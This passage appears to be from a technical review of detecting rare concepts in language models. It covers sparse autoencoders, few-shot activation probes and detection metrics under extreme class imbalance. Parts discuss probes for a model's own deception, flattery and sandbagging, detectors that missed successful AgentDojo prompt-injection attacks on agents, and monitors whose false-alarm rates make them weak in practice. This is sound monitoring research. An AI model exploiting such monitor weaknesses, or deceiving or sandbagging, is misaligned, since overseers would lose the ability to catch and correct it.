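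They also examined what the SAEs failed to reconstruct. A linear map could predict less of the medical SAEs' error from the original activations, which suggests that these SAEs had missed fewer linear features. This is better evidence of new latents than explained variance alone, but it doesn't show that the features were rare. The comparison used medical text, which gives the medical SAEs an advantage. About 94% of their training examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, so part of the gain could come from the way such questions are written.

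General SAEs sometimes reconstruct activations on medical text well. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general SAEs on a medical model, MedGemma-4B, with 100 medical and 100 general prompts. The SAEs left 0.28% of the variance unexplained on the medical prompts and 0.26% on the general ones. An average error this small leaves little room for a domain SAE to improve reconstruction, but the general SAEs could still lack latents for many rare diseases.

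Specialisation can do a lot of damage outside the domain. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, continued training a general SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on a billion tokens from each of three domains. Before this, the SAE explained 0.719 of the variance on general text. Full finetuning improved the chosen domain but left the SAE much worse at everything else:

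| Domain | Original SAE, domain text | Full finetuning, domain text | Full finetuning, general text | Add-on SAE, domain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.850 | 0.515 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.837 | 0.448 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.829 | 0.517 | 0.725 |

The last column shows their alternative. They freeze the original SAE and train a smaller second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict the first one's error, x − x̂, from the activation x. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second SAE has no decoder offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fire, and explained variance on general text stays at about 0.72. But with fewer than 100 million training tokens, the second SAE could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%.

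Muhamed and colleagues finetuned the whole SAE, so it may have lost general features too. They ran both physics tests on physics text, so the tests couldn't detect losses on other text. They also used far less data than Koriagin and colleagues, so any loss may have been smaller.

The chemistry add-on gained latents for hydrogen, oxygen in chemical contexts and the stability of compounds. The hydrogen latent was clearly new, since the most similar latent in the original SAE was about personal relationships. But one would expect hydrogen and oxygen to be the most common elements in chemistry text. Some concepts are very rare even within their own domain, as thulium is in chemistry.

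### How much data, and which?

Judged only by average quality, SAEs could manage with far less training data than they usually get. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million, across three language models and four SAE designs. With 50 million tokens or fewer, reconstruction and the detection of common concepts from a single latent were often close to the 500-million-token results.

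The latents themselves needed more data to stabilize. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Some of the remaining difference may be due to chance, since even Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs, trained on identical data, shared only 30% of their latents. Ghosh and colleagues don't break these results down by how often latents fire. But a feature that fires once per million tokens has about 500 examples in the full data and five in the smallest set, so the finding that 5 million tokens are often enough probably doesn't apply to it.

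They also tested farthest-point sampling, which makes the selection more varied by repeatedly picking the activation furthest from those already chosen. This method doesn't require naming the rare concepts in advance, but it mostly picked long activation vectors. With 5 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, their average length was 29% above normal. As with tilting, an activation can be unusual without representing something rare. The resulting SAEs had latents that were easier to explain in 79% of comparisons, but their reconstruction was worse than with random selection. It is unknown whether they contained more rare concepts.

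Rare latents may also remain unreliable even with more training data. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested whether latents that fire on a text also fire on a paraphrase of it, using SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents. Common latents nearly always did. Rare ones did so less reliably, especially in the widest SAE, and this held with 200,000, 1 million and 10 million training tokens. Paraphrasing tended to displace latents that had barely made it into the active set. The rare latents in this test weren't extremely rare, since an average text activated 131 of them, and 10 million tokens is a small training set. Still, a researcher who finds a thulium latent should check that it fires on several wordings.

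### Someone has to name the domain

Retrieval needs a seed, so it can only find concepts in a domain that someone has thought of. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a narrow seed can miss the rarer parts of a subject. A physics seed with only words like "energy" and "force" would probably be too narrow. If the researcher can already name the exact concept, it may be simpler to train a probe on labelled or synthetic examples. Specialised SAEs make most sense when the researcher can name the domain but not everything in it, for example to find out which obscure metals a model distinguishes.

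The model's own behaviour is harder to cover by choosing training data. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case where this did help, in which SAEs trained on chat had latents for refusing a request but SAEs trained on ordinary text did not. Muhamed and colleagues suggest deception as another use for their method, but a seed of passages about lying would mostly retrieve text about other people's lies. To capture a model's own deception, a researcher would need conversations in which the model was misleading someone.

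## How many examples does a probe need to detect a rare concept?

One to ten positive examples can sometimes train a useful probe if the researcher also has hundreds or thousands of negative examples. The best evidence comes from experiments on spam and dishonesty, which are common in language models' training data. A concept that takes many forms probably needs more positive examples, because a few can't cover every form.

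### Training on very unequal classes

Most probes use logistic regression. For an activation x, the probe computes a score s = w·x + b and converts it to a probability:

- probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))
- loss on a positive: −log p
- loss on a negative: −log(1 − p)

Training minimizes the total loss over w and b, usually with a penalty that keeps w short. The direction of w determines how the probe ranks examples. The intercept b shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking or AUROC, but it does affect which examples pass a given threshold.

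When negatives far outnumber positives, the most visible effect is on the intercept. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, gives an example in one dimension, with a single positive at x = 1 and N negatives spread in a bell curve around 0 (standard deviation 1). The last column follows from the fitted values:

| Negatives | Intercept b | Weight w | Probability for the positive itself |
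|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.19 | 1.575 | 17% |
| 100 | −5.15 | 1.071 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | −7.42 | 1.011 | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | −9.71 | 1.002 | 0.017% |
| 100,000 | −12.01 | 1.000 | 0.0017% |

In the later rows, each tenfold increase in negatives lowers the intercept by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. With 1,000 negatives, the probe gives the only positive example a probability of 0.16%, so a researcher who flags cases above 50% would miss it. But the weight has almost reached its final value, and the ranking of examples is the same in every row.

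Lowering the threshold or weighting the classes solves this problem. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, balanced class weights make each positive count 350 times as much as a negative. If the researcher knows how common the concept is where the probe will be used, they can also correct the probabilities directly. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives a case a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one case in 1,000 is positive in use, the researcher must divide the odds by 999, which lowers the probability to about 0.9%. This correction assumes that positives and negatives each look the same in use as they did in training.

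None of these corrections improves the direction of w, because counting five emails 350 times each adds no information about what a sixth would look like. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found this in data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. Rebalancing the data by discarding negatives, duplicating positives or creating artificial positives between the real ones left AUROC at 0.79 to 0.80. At a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected model had recall of about 30%. Rebalancing raised recall to around 70%, but so did lowering the threshold to 19%. In simulations with 1% positives, discarding negatives often lowered AUROC.

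Those models had at most 24 inputs, whereas a probe has thousands (3,584 for activations in Gemma-2-9B). When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some direction almost always separates the positives from the negatives perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit to the training set is no evidence that a probe has found the right direction. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that on separable data, class weights don't change the direction that a linear classifier eventually reaches when trained without a regularization penalty, though they can change how fast it gets there. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same in experiments on synthetic data.

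### Experiments with one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested the situation that someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour would face, with very few positives and plenty of negatives. They used two tasks:

- **Spam.** Probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B separated spam from legitimate emails in the Enron-Spam dataset. The researchers also tested these probes on spam text messages, which were not in the training data.
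- **Dishonesty.** Probes on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct looked for dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark. MASK first asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then applies pressure to answer differently, for instance by saying that the user's boss has a different answer in mind.

For both tasks, they kept only examples where the model had shown it could give the right answer. They then trained probes on varying numbers of positives, with either an equal number of negatives or all the available ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). They repeated this with 10 random splits of the data. The main experiments had no validation set, because someone with only three positives would need all of them for training.

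The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives found at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
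| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives helped the probes find about nine more of every hundred spam emails. With 50 or more positives, the extra negatives made little difference to AUROC.

One possible reason for the results on text messages is that the legitimate emails all came from Enron employees, so a probe trained on 1,750 of them may partly learn to recognise anything that doesn't look like Enron email. If so, extra negatives would help only when they resemble the negatives the probe will be used on.

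The designs also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had lower AUROC than the other designs when trained with the extra negatives. They often achieved high recall when trained on balanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the negatives may have overwhelmed the attention probes. They describe using class weights only for the linear and SAE probes, which could explain part of the difference. They also appear to have chosen the five best designs by their test results, which someone with only a few positives couldn't do.

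Larger models usually needed fewer positive examples. The researchers repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the advantage of the larger models was clearest with one to ten positives. The trend was uneven, and on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than the 4-billion one. They probed only one layer of each model, so a poor choice of layer could explain some of this unevenness.

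Spam was rare only in the probe's training data. It is common on the web, so Gemma-2-9B had probably learned a clear representation of it. A model may represent thulium much less clearly, and the same number of positives would then give a worse probe. The test sets were also half positive, so the results give little indication of how many false alarms a probe would raise where positives are very rare.

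### Why extra negatives can help

Consider the simplest possible probe, which takes the average positive activation minus the average negative one as its direction. Suppose activations in each class vary around their average with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. With n positives and N negatives, the expected squared error in the direction is

dσ²(1/n + 1/N)

The bracket is 0.4 for five positives and five negatives. Increasing the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.2006, about as much as doubling both classes to ten would. The remaining error comes almost entirely from the positives, and adding more negatives cannot reduce it below dσ²/n. With 50 positives, extra negatives also roughly halve the bracket, but it starts at only 0.04, which is consistent with the small gains in that range.

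Negatives also show which directions vary a lot in ordinary text. Owen proves that as the number of negatives grows, the weights of a logistic regression approach a limit. If the negatives follow a bell curve, this limit is

w = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀)

where x̄ is the average of the positives, μ₀ the average of the negatives, and Σ₀ the covariance matrix of the negatives, which records how much they vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which ordinary text varies a lot.

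For example, suppose positives differ from negatives by 1 unit in each of two directions. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, which might reflect something irrelevant, such as email length. A probe that weights the two directions equally has an AUROC of 0.56, because the irrelevant variation is much larger than the difference between the classes. Owen's formula gives the noisy direction a hundredth of the weight of the other, which raises AUROC to 0.76. A researcher can estimate this variation from thousands of negatives, but not from five.

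Owen's limit depends on the positives only through their average. He illustrates this with data on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a target. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their average changed the intercept a lot, but the other weights only a little compared with their statistical uncertainty.

Owen's result depends on conditions that probes often don't meet. The negatives have to surround the average of the positives, which can't happen when a plane separates the two classes perfectly, so in practice a probe depends on its penalty to settle on a direction. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022) also shows that the number of negatives needed to reach the limit grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the average positive and the average negative. By the paper's variance formula,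 estimating a single weight to within about 0.1 takes about 540 negatives when that distance is one standard deviation, but about 8 million when it is three. (The paper's text gives roughly 100 million for the second case.) However, positives that far from the negatives are also easier to tell apart from them.

Adding negatives does not always help, though. In *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025) exactly solved a simplified model of a linear classifier. When one class made up most of the training set, the classifier could get a low error from its intercept alone, without finding the right direction. The best share of positives was generally not 50%, and it depended on the amount of data, the noise in training and how rare the anomalies really were. But they kept the total number of examples fixed, so more negatives meant fewer positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim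 added negatives without removing any positives, which is more realistic when negatives take almost no effort to collect.

For a thulium probe, the choice of negative examples may matter more than their number. A thousand random web pages would contain very little about rare metals, so a probe could separate them from thulium passages by detecting chemistry in general. A few dozen passages about erbium and ytterbium, thulium's neighbours in the periodic table, would rule out that shortcut.

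### Concepts with many forms

Five spam emails might include an advertisement, a fake lottery prize and three offers of cheap medicine. If a concept has ten equally common forms, five random positive examples cover about four of them on average, and ten cover between six and seven. Seeing all ten forms takes about 29 examples on average.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that the number of examples a probe needs depends on the variety of forms a concept takes, rather than on how hard each form is to detect. Changing how the examples were generated affected how well the probes did overall, but not which concepts needed the most data. The paper also cites an earlier result in which truthfulness probes were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. Different concepts can need different numbers of examples, so a count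 that worked for one is a poor guide to another.

According to Owen's result, a linear probe trained with many negative examples mainly learns the average of its positive examples. If two forms of a concept move activations at right angles to each other, the average lies halfway between them and matches neither particularly well. Adding examples of a missing form can then help, even when the probe already has many examples of the others.

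Thulium is easier to detect in this respect than deception. Passages about thulium mostly share a name and a subject, but a model could mislead someone by inventing a fact, leaving one out, or pretending not to know how to do something.

### Do SAE latents make better inputs than raw activations?

A probe can also take the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as input. The usual method is to run the activation through the encoder, keep the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, and fit a logistic regression to only those latents. With k = 16, the probe has 16 weights to learn instead of thousands, which ought to help when positive examples are scarce.

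But the researcher also has to choose the latents using the same few positives. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire on 10% of texts for reasons unrelated to the concept. With two positives, about ten of these latents will fire on both by chance. With five positives, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them fires on all five. If the SAE has no latent for the concept, the researcher can at best combine latents for related things.

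*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of input on 113 datasets, mostly using layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from identifying basketball players to predicting whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good alternatives. For each dataset, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, then picked the best one on validation data and recorded its test AUROC. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates.

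Adding SAE probes didn't help on average. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average AUROC fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as 2 training examples or by varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Average AUROC didn't improve meaningfully at any setting, although SAE probes were selected for up to 40 datasets.

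The positives in these settings are far from rare. In a training set of 1,000 examples, 5% is 50 positives, which is in the range where Tyagi and Heimersheim found that extra negatives made little difference. The smallest training sets had very few positives but equally few negatives, so the comparison leaves out the case of five positives and thousands of negatives, where an SAE might help more. But in that case, hardly any positives would be left for choosing between methods on validation data.

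Kantamneni and colleagues also tested how well the probes worked when the data changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The latent was much more active on the English phrase than on its translations, and did not fire on the French one at all. A thulium latent might likewise fail to fire on the metal's name in other languages.

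A negative result from Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, then tested them on different datasets and on ways of disguising a request that were not in the training data. A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect on the new data, with an AUROC of over 0.999. Probes on a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents could fit it, but did worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

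They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On the new data, its AUROC was 0.048 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. With 4,046 training examples, this experiment didn't test scarcity. But an SAE could easily lose more information about a concept that is rare in its training data than about harmful requests, which are fairly common in chat data.

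The idea had looked more promising in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers for dangerous biological requests on synthetic prompts. On synthetic test sets, SAE latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better, if the researchers used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, latents had an AUROC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90. Adding more biology text to the SAE's training data improved results on every test set except the human-written one.

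Some of the SAE probes' advantage may have come from combining information across tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value over the whole text, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also combined tokens, using attention.

The main exception is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, was its customer, so both had an interest in a good result. They wanted to find personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, they trained probes only on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes had higher recall on the real messages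 than any other kind of probe, including attention probes, and their performance fell less from synthetic to real messages.

A small language model finetuned for the task did equally well when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of the personal information, and better when a partial match was enough. In tests on synthetic data in English only, ordinary probes did better than SAE probes. Goodfire suggests that its result differs from earlier ones because its SAE was relatively small (32,768 latents), the task was to label each token instead of a whole text, and much of the data was in Japanese, which the underlying model handled less well.

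The choice of classifier might also have mattered. Goodfire's best probes used decision trees, which split the data on one input at a time. This works better on latents, which often stand for something specific, than on raw activations, where a single coordinate usually has no particular meaning. But the team also tried logistic regression on the raw activations and found that trees worked better, so the choice of classifier can't be the whole explanation. Names and addresses are common in text, so the result doesn't show that an SAE would help with a concept that was rare in its training data.

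Newer methods have made little difference. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested a design whose latents are more consistent between training runs. It did about as well as the strongest SAEs on the same 113 tasks when using only the best one or five latents, and the differences were mostly marginal.

Researchers can also reduce the number of weights in a probe without using an SAE. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* kept only a few principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most. The resulting probes did nearly as well on three deception datasets they weren't trained on as probes trained on those datasets. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) used directions that separate different characters a model can play. Probes on a few of these directions carried over better to new datasets than probes on raw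 activations.

This could work badly for a rare concept if the components come from ordinary text. Rare features add little to the variance, just as they add little to an SAE's loss, so the thulium direction would be among the last directions kept.

### Synthetic positives

When real positives are scarce, a researcher can ask a language model to write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones that differed in structure and content. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the five best probes' AUROC by an average of 0.026 and their recall by an average of 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Tripling the number of positives worked best on average across all 13 probe designs.

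Adding more synthetic emails than that made the probes worse on average, especially when the researchers started with very few real ones. At 10 or 20 times the original number, the probes seemed to fit the style of the generated text. Some generated emails were also very similar, although the researchers had rejected exact duplicates. SAE probes, however, kept improving even at 20 times. Probes that compare an activation with the average of each class got much worse, probably because many similar emails pull the average towards themselves.

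A probe can also learn other stylistic patterns in synthetic text. In Anthropic's synthetic prompts, requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit or italics, appeared mostly in the harmless examples, so the classifiers learned to treat them as a sign of harmlessness. When Bricken and colleagues added formatting requests to harmful prompts, classifiers based on latents and classifiers based on raw activations both rated almost all of these prompts harmless.

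The same thing can happen whenever positives and negatives come from different sources. Smith and colleagues noticed that only their harmless examples contained questions, because the harmful ones were all instructions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI text more often ended with a full stop and the human text with a space. A thulium probe trained on AI-written positives and human-written negatives could score highly by detecting AI writing.

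The researchers found these flaws partly by reading descriptions of the latents that a probe relied on most. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that running an ordinary probe on a large body of text and reading what it scores highest can also reveal some of them. It is also safer to have the same model write the negatives, using the same instructions but a different subject, and to keep any real positives for testing.

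Probes trained on synthetic data can still work well on real text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect situations where someone could be seriously harmed. The probes' average AUROC on varied real-world data was above 0.91. Readers can usually tell from the text whether a situation is dangerous, so a synthetic conversation can contain the same evidence as a real one.

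Deception is harder to imitate in training data. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compared probes trained on a model's own responses with probes trained on text from elsewhere. Probes for behaviours visible in the text carried over fairly well to new kinds of data, but probes for deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance were much less reliable. This fits the distinction between text about lying and a model's own deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim add that if only the misaligned model itself can produce realistic examples of some misbehaviour, nobody can easily check whether those examples are accurate or varied enough to train on.

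## How should a detector be tested when positives are very rare?

A detector for something very rare should be tested on tens of thousands of negatives, because even a tiny false positive rate can make nearly all of its alarms false. Its accuracy and AUROC can still be excellent in that case, so the most useful results are its recall at a false positive rate its users can tolerate, and the resulting precision at the prevalence they expect.

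### From false positives to precision

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. True alarms make up a share πR of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − π)F, so

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains the behaviour that a probe should detect, and the probe has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 positives and 9,999 of the 999,900 negatives. Its precision would be 90/10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged conversations, on average, to find one real case. On a test set that was half positive, like the ones Tyagi and Heimersheim used for their spam and dishonesty probes, the same probe would have a precision of 98.9%.

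Better recall would hardly help. Raising it from 90% to 100% would increase precision from 0.89% to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false positive rate tenfold would increase it to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be true, true and false alarms must be equally common, which requires F = πR/(1 − π). Here that is about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 negatives. The table assumes a recall of 90% throughout:

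| Prevalence | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1 in a million | 0.009% | 0.00009% |

### Why accuracy and AUROC hide the problem

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* that a detector which never flags anything has an accuracy of 1 − π. At a prevalence π of 1 in 10,000, that is 99.99%. The probe in the example finds 90% of the positives, but its accuracy is only 99% because of its false alarms.

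Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged, at least ranks the two detectors correctly, giving the useless one 50% and the probe 94.5%. But the probe's score doesn't show that 99 out of 100 of its alarms are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), about a challenge to find early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, criticises balanced accuracy for this reason.

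AUROC has a similar weakness. It is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, so adding negatives of the same kind doesn't change it. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a detector on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. Its AUROC was 0.8 both times. At a threshold that found 500 of the positives, the detector raised 160 false alarms in the smaller set and 1,600 in the larger one, so its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

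AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated a second detector that also had an AUROC of 0.8 but ranked more of the positives at the very top. At a false positive rate of 1%, their score distributions imply a recall of about 4% for the first detector and 32% for the second.

Real detectors also raise mostly false alarms when positives are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that look for signs of an attack in the record of an AI agent's actions. In the earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They tested one detector, which had an AUROC of 0.879, using a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data. On test data, it had a recall of 77% and a false positive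 rate of 19%. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision would be 7.6%, with 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% did, its precision would be 0.4%, or about 250 alarms for each attack found.

### Does AUPRC solve it?

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on prevalence. A detector that assigns scores at random has precision equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so its AUPRC also equals the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.05 is therefore no better than chance when 5% of cases are positive, but it is 500 times chance when 1 in 10,000 cases are positive.

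The case for AUPRC is that it shows weak precision that AUROC can hide. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, on data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The program with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054, which is about 6.6 times the chance level of 0.008 but still low. Another program had the best AUPRC, 0.106, with an AUROC of 0.772, so the choice of measure changed which program ranked first.

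McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUPRC is generally better than AUROC when positives are rare. They found this claim in 424 publications. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

Their argument starts from two formulas. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, F(t) the false positive rate when that score is the threshold, and s(t) the share of all cases that score above it. E stands for the average over all positives:

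- AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]
- AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[F(t) / s(t)]

The second formula follows from the definition of precision. False positives make up a share (1 − π)F(t) of all cases, and dividing by s(t), the share of cases flagged, gives the share of flagged cases that are false positives. Apart from the constant (1 − π), the formulas differ only in the division by s(t). When a threshold flags very few cases, s(t) is small, so a false positive near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC much more than one further down.

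For example, suppose a detector ranks 100 cases, two of them positive, and places the positives 2nd and 50th. Each has a negative directly above it. The table shows what happens if the detector swaps one of these pairs into the right order, with AUPRC calculated as the average of the precision at each positive:

| Ranks of the two positives | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 50 (original) | 0.750 | 0.270 |
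| 1 and 50 | 0.755 | 0.520 |
| 2 and 49 | 0.755 | 0.2704 |

Both corrections raise AUROC by the same amount, but the one at the top raises AUPRC about 600 times as much as the other. McDermott and colleagues prove that every correction of two neighbouring cases adds the same amount to AUROC, while corrections at higher scores add more to AUPRC.

This preference can disadvantage groups in which positives are rarer. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, and the researchers repeatedly tried small random changes to the ranking and kept the one that most improved the overall score. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups about equally, whereas choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives and made the ranking within the other group worse. On real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and the bias grew as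 the difference in prevalence increased. For a thulium detector, the groups might be questions to a metals supplier and messages to a general chatbot. If researchers pooled the two and chose the detector with the best AUPRC, they would mostly be choosing for performance on the supplier's questions.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how they will be used, when missing a positive is especially harmful, and when different groups should benefit equally. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs.

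Many detectors of rare model behaviour resemble the drug example, because people have time to read only a few alarms. That limit, rather than the rarity of positives, is why AUPRC can suit them. The recommendation to use AUROC when misses are serious is also less convincing when positives are extremely rare. A user worried about misses might accept a low threshold, but at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a false positive rate of 30% means about 3,000 false alarms for each positive found. Much of AUROC comes from thresholds that produce too many false alarms for even a very cautious user.

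AUPRC values from test sets with different shares of positives aren't comparable. Abbasi and colleagues avoid this problem by recalculating precision at a stated prevalence before computing the area. With this method, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had an AUPRC of 0.523 at 10% prevalence, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%, although its ranking of the test cases was the same each time.

### Recall at a low false positive rate

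Neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve shows how many false alarms users will have to deal with. Researchers therefore have to choose a false positive rate that users can tolerate and measure recall at that rate.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds for probes on language models and agents. Gao chose each threshold on a separate set of negatives so that, with 95% confidence, it would flag at most 5% or 10% of new negatives of the same kind, and then applied it to test data. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined a probe with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957, but its recall at the 5% limit was only 64%.

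Part of this shortfall came from the small number of negatives used to set the threshold. With only 69, Gao had to set it at the highest score of any negative, and the monitor flagged just 0.7% of the test negatives. A larger set might have justified a lower threshold and so raised recall.

The result was worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that an agent reads. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts at a task, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. Other monitors exceeded the 10% limit, raising false alarms in 18.7 to 20% of cases. Gao calculates that the probability of a rate as high as 18.7% would have been about 0.2% if the negatives used to set the threshold had resembled those in the test. A threshold that works on one set of negatives may therefore fail on another.

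A higher AUROC can even go with worse performance at the thresholds that matter. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared their probe, ICP, with three language models that judged the text of a request. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity, ICP had the highest AUROC, 0.962, while the language models scored 0.948 to 0.957. Over false positive rates up to 10%, all three language models did better than ICP, with partial AUROCs of 0.877 to 0.893 against 0.867. (They scaled this partial score so that chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1.)

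Gao also trained a probe specifically for false positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and Gao had already seen the test data. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

These limits are still far too loose for the example at the start of this section, which requires a false positive rate of 0.009%. A rate of 5% is more than 500 times higher, and a probe's recall at 5% is weak evidence of its recall at 0.009%.

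| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which detector ranks cases better, if nobody knows how people will use it? | AUROC |
| Which detector has the better top of the ranking, at a known prevalence? | AUPRC at that prevalence |
| How many positives will it find with an affordable number of false alarms? | Recall at a fixed low false positive rate |
| What share of its alarms will be real? | Precision at a fixed threshold and a stated prevalence |

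### Does a description fit a rare latent?

The same problem arises when researchers test the description of a sparse autoencoder latent by using it to predict when the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on 1 in 1,000 passages, all about thulium, and its description matches all of them plus an equal number of unrelated passages. The description wrongly matches only 0.1% of the passages on which the latent doesn't fire, so as a yes-or-no prediction it has an AUROC of 0.9995, even though half of its matches are wrong.

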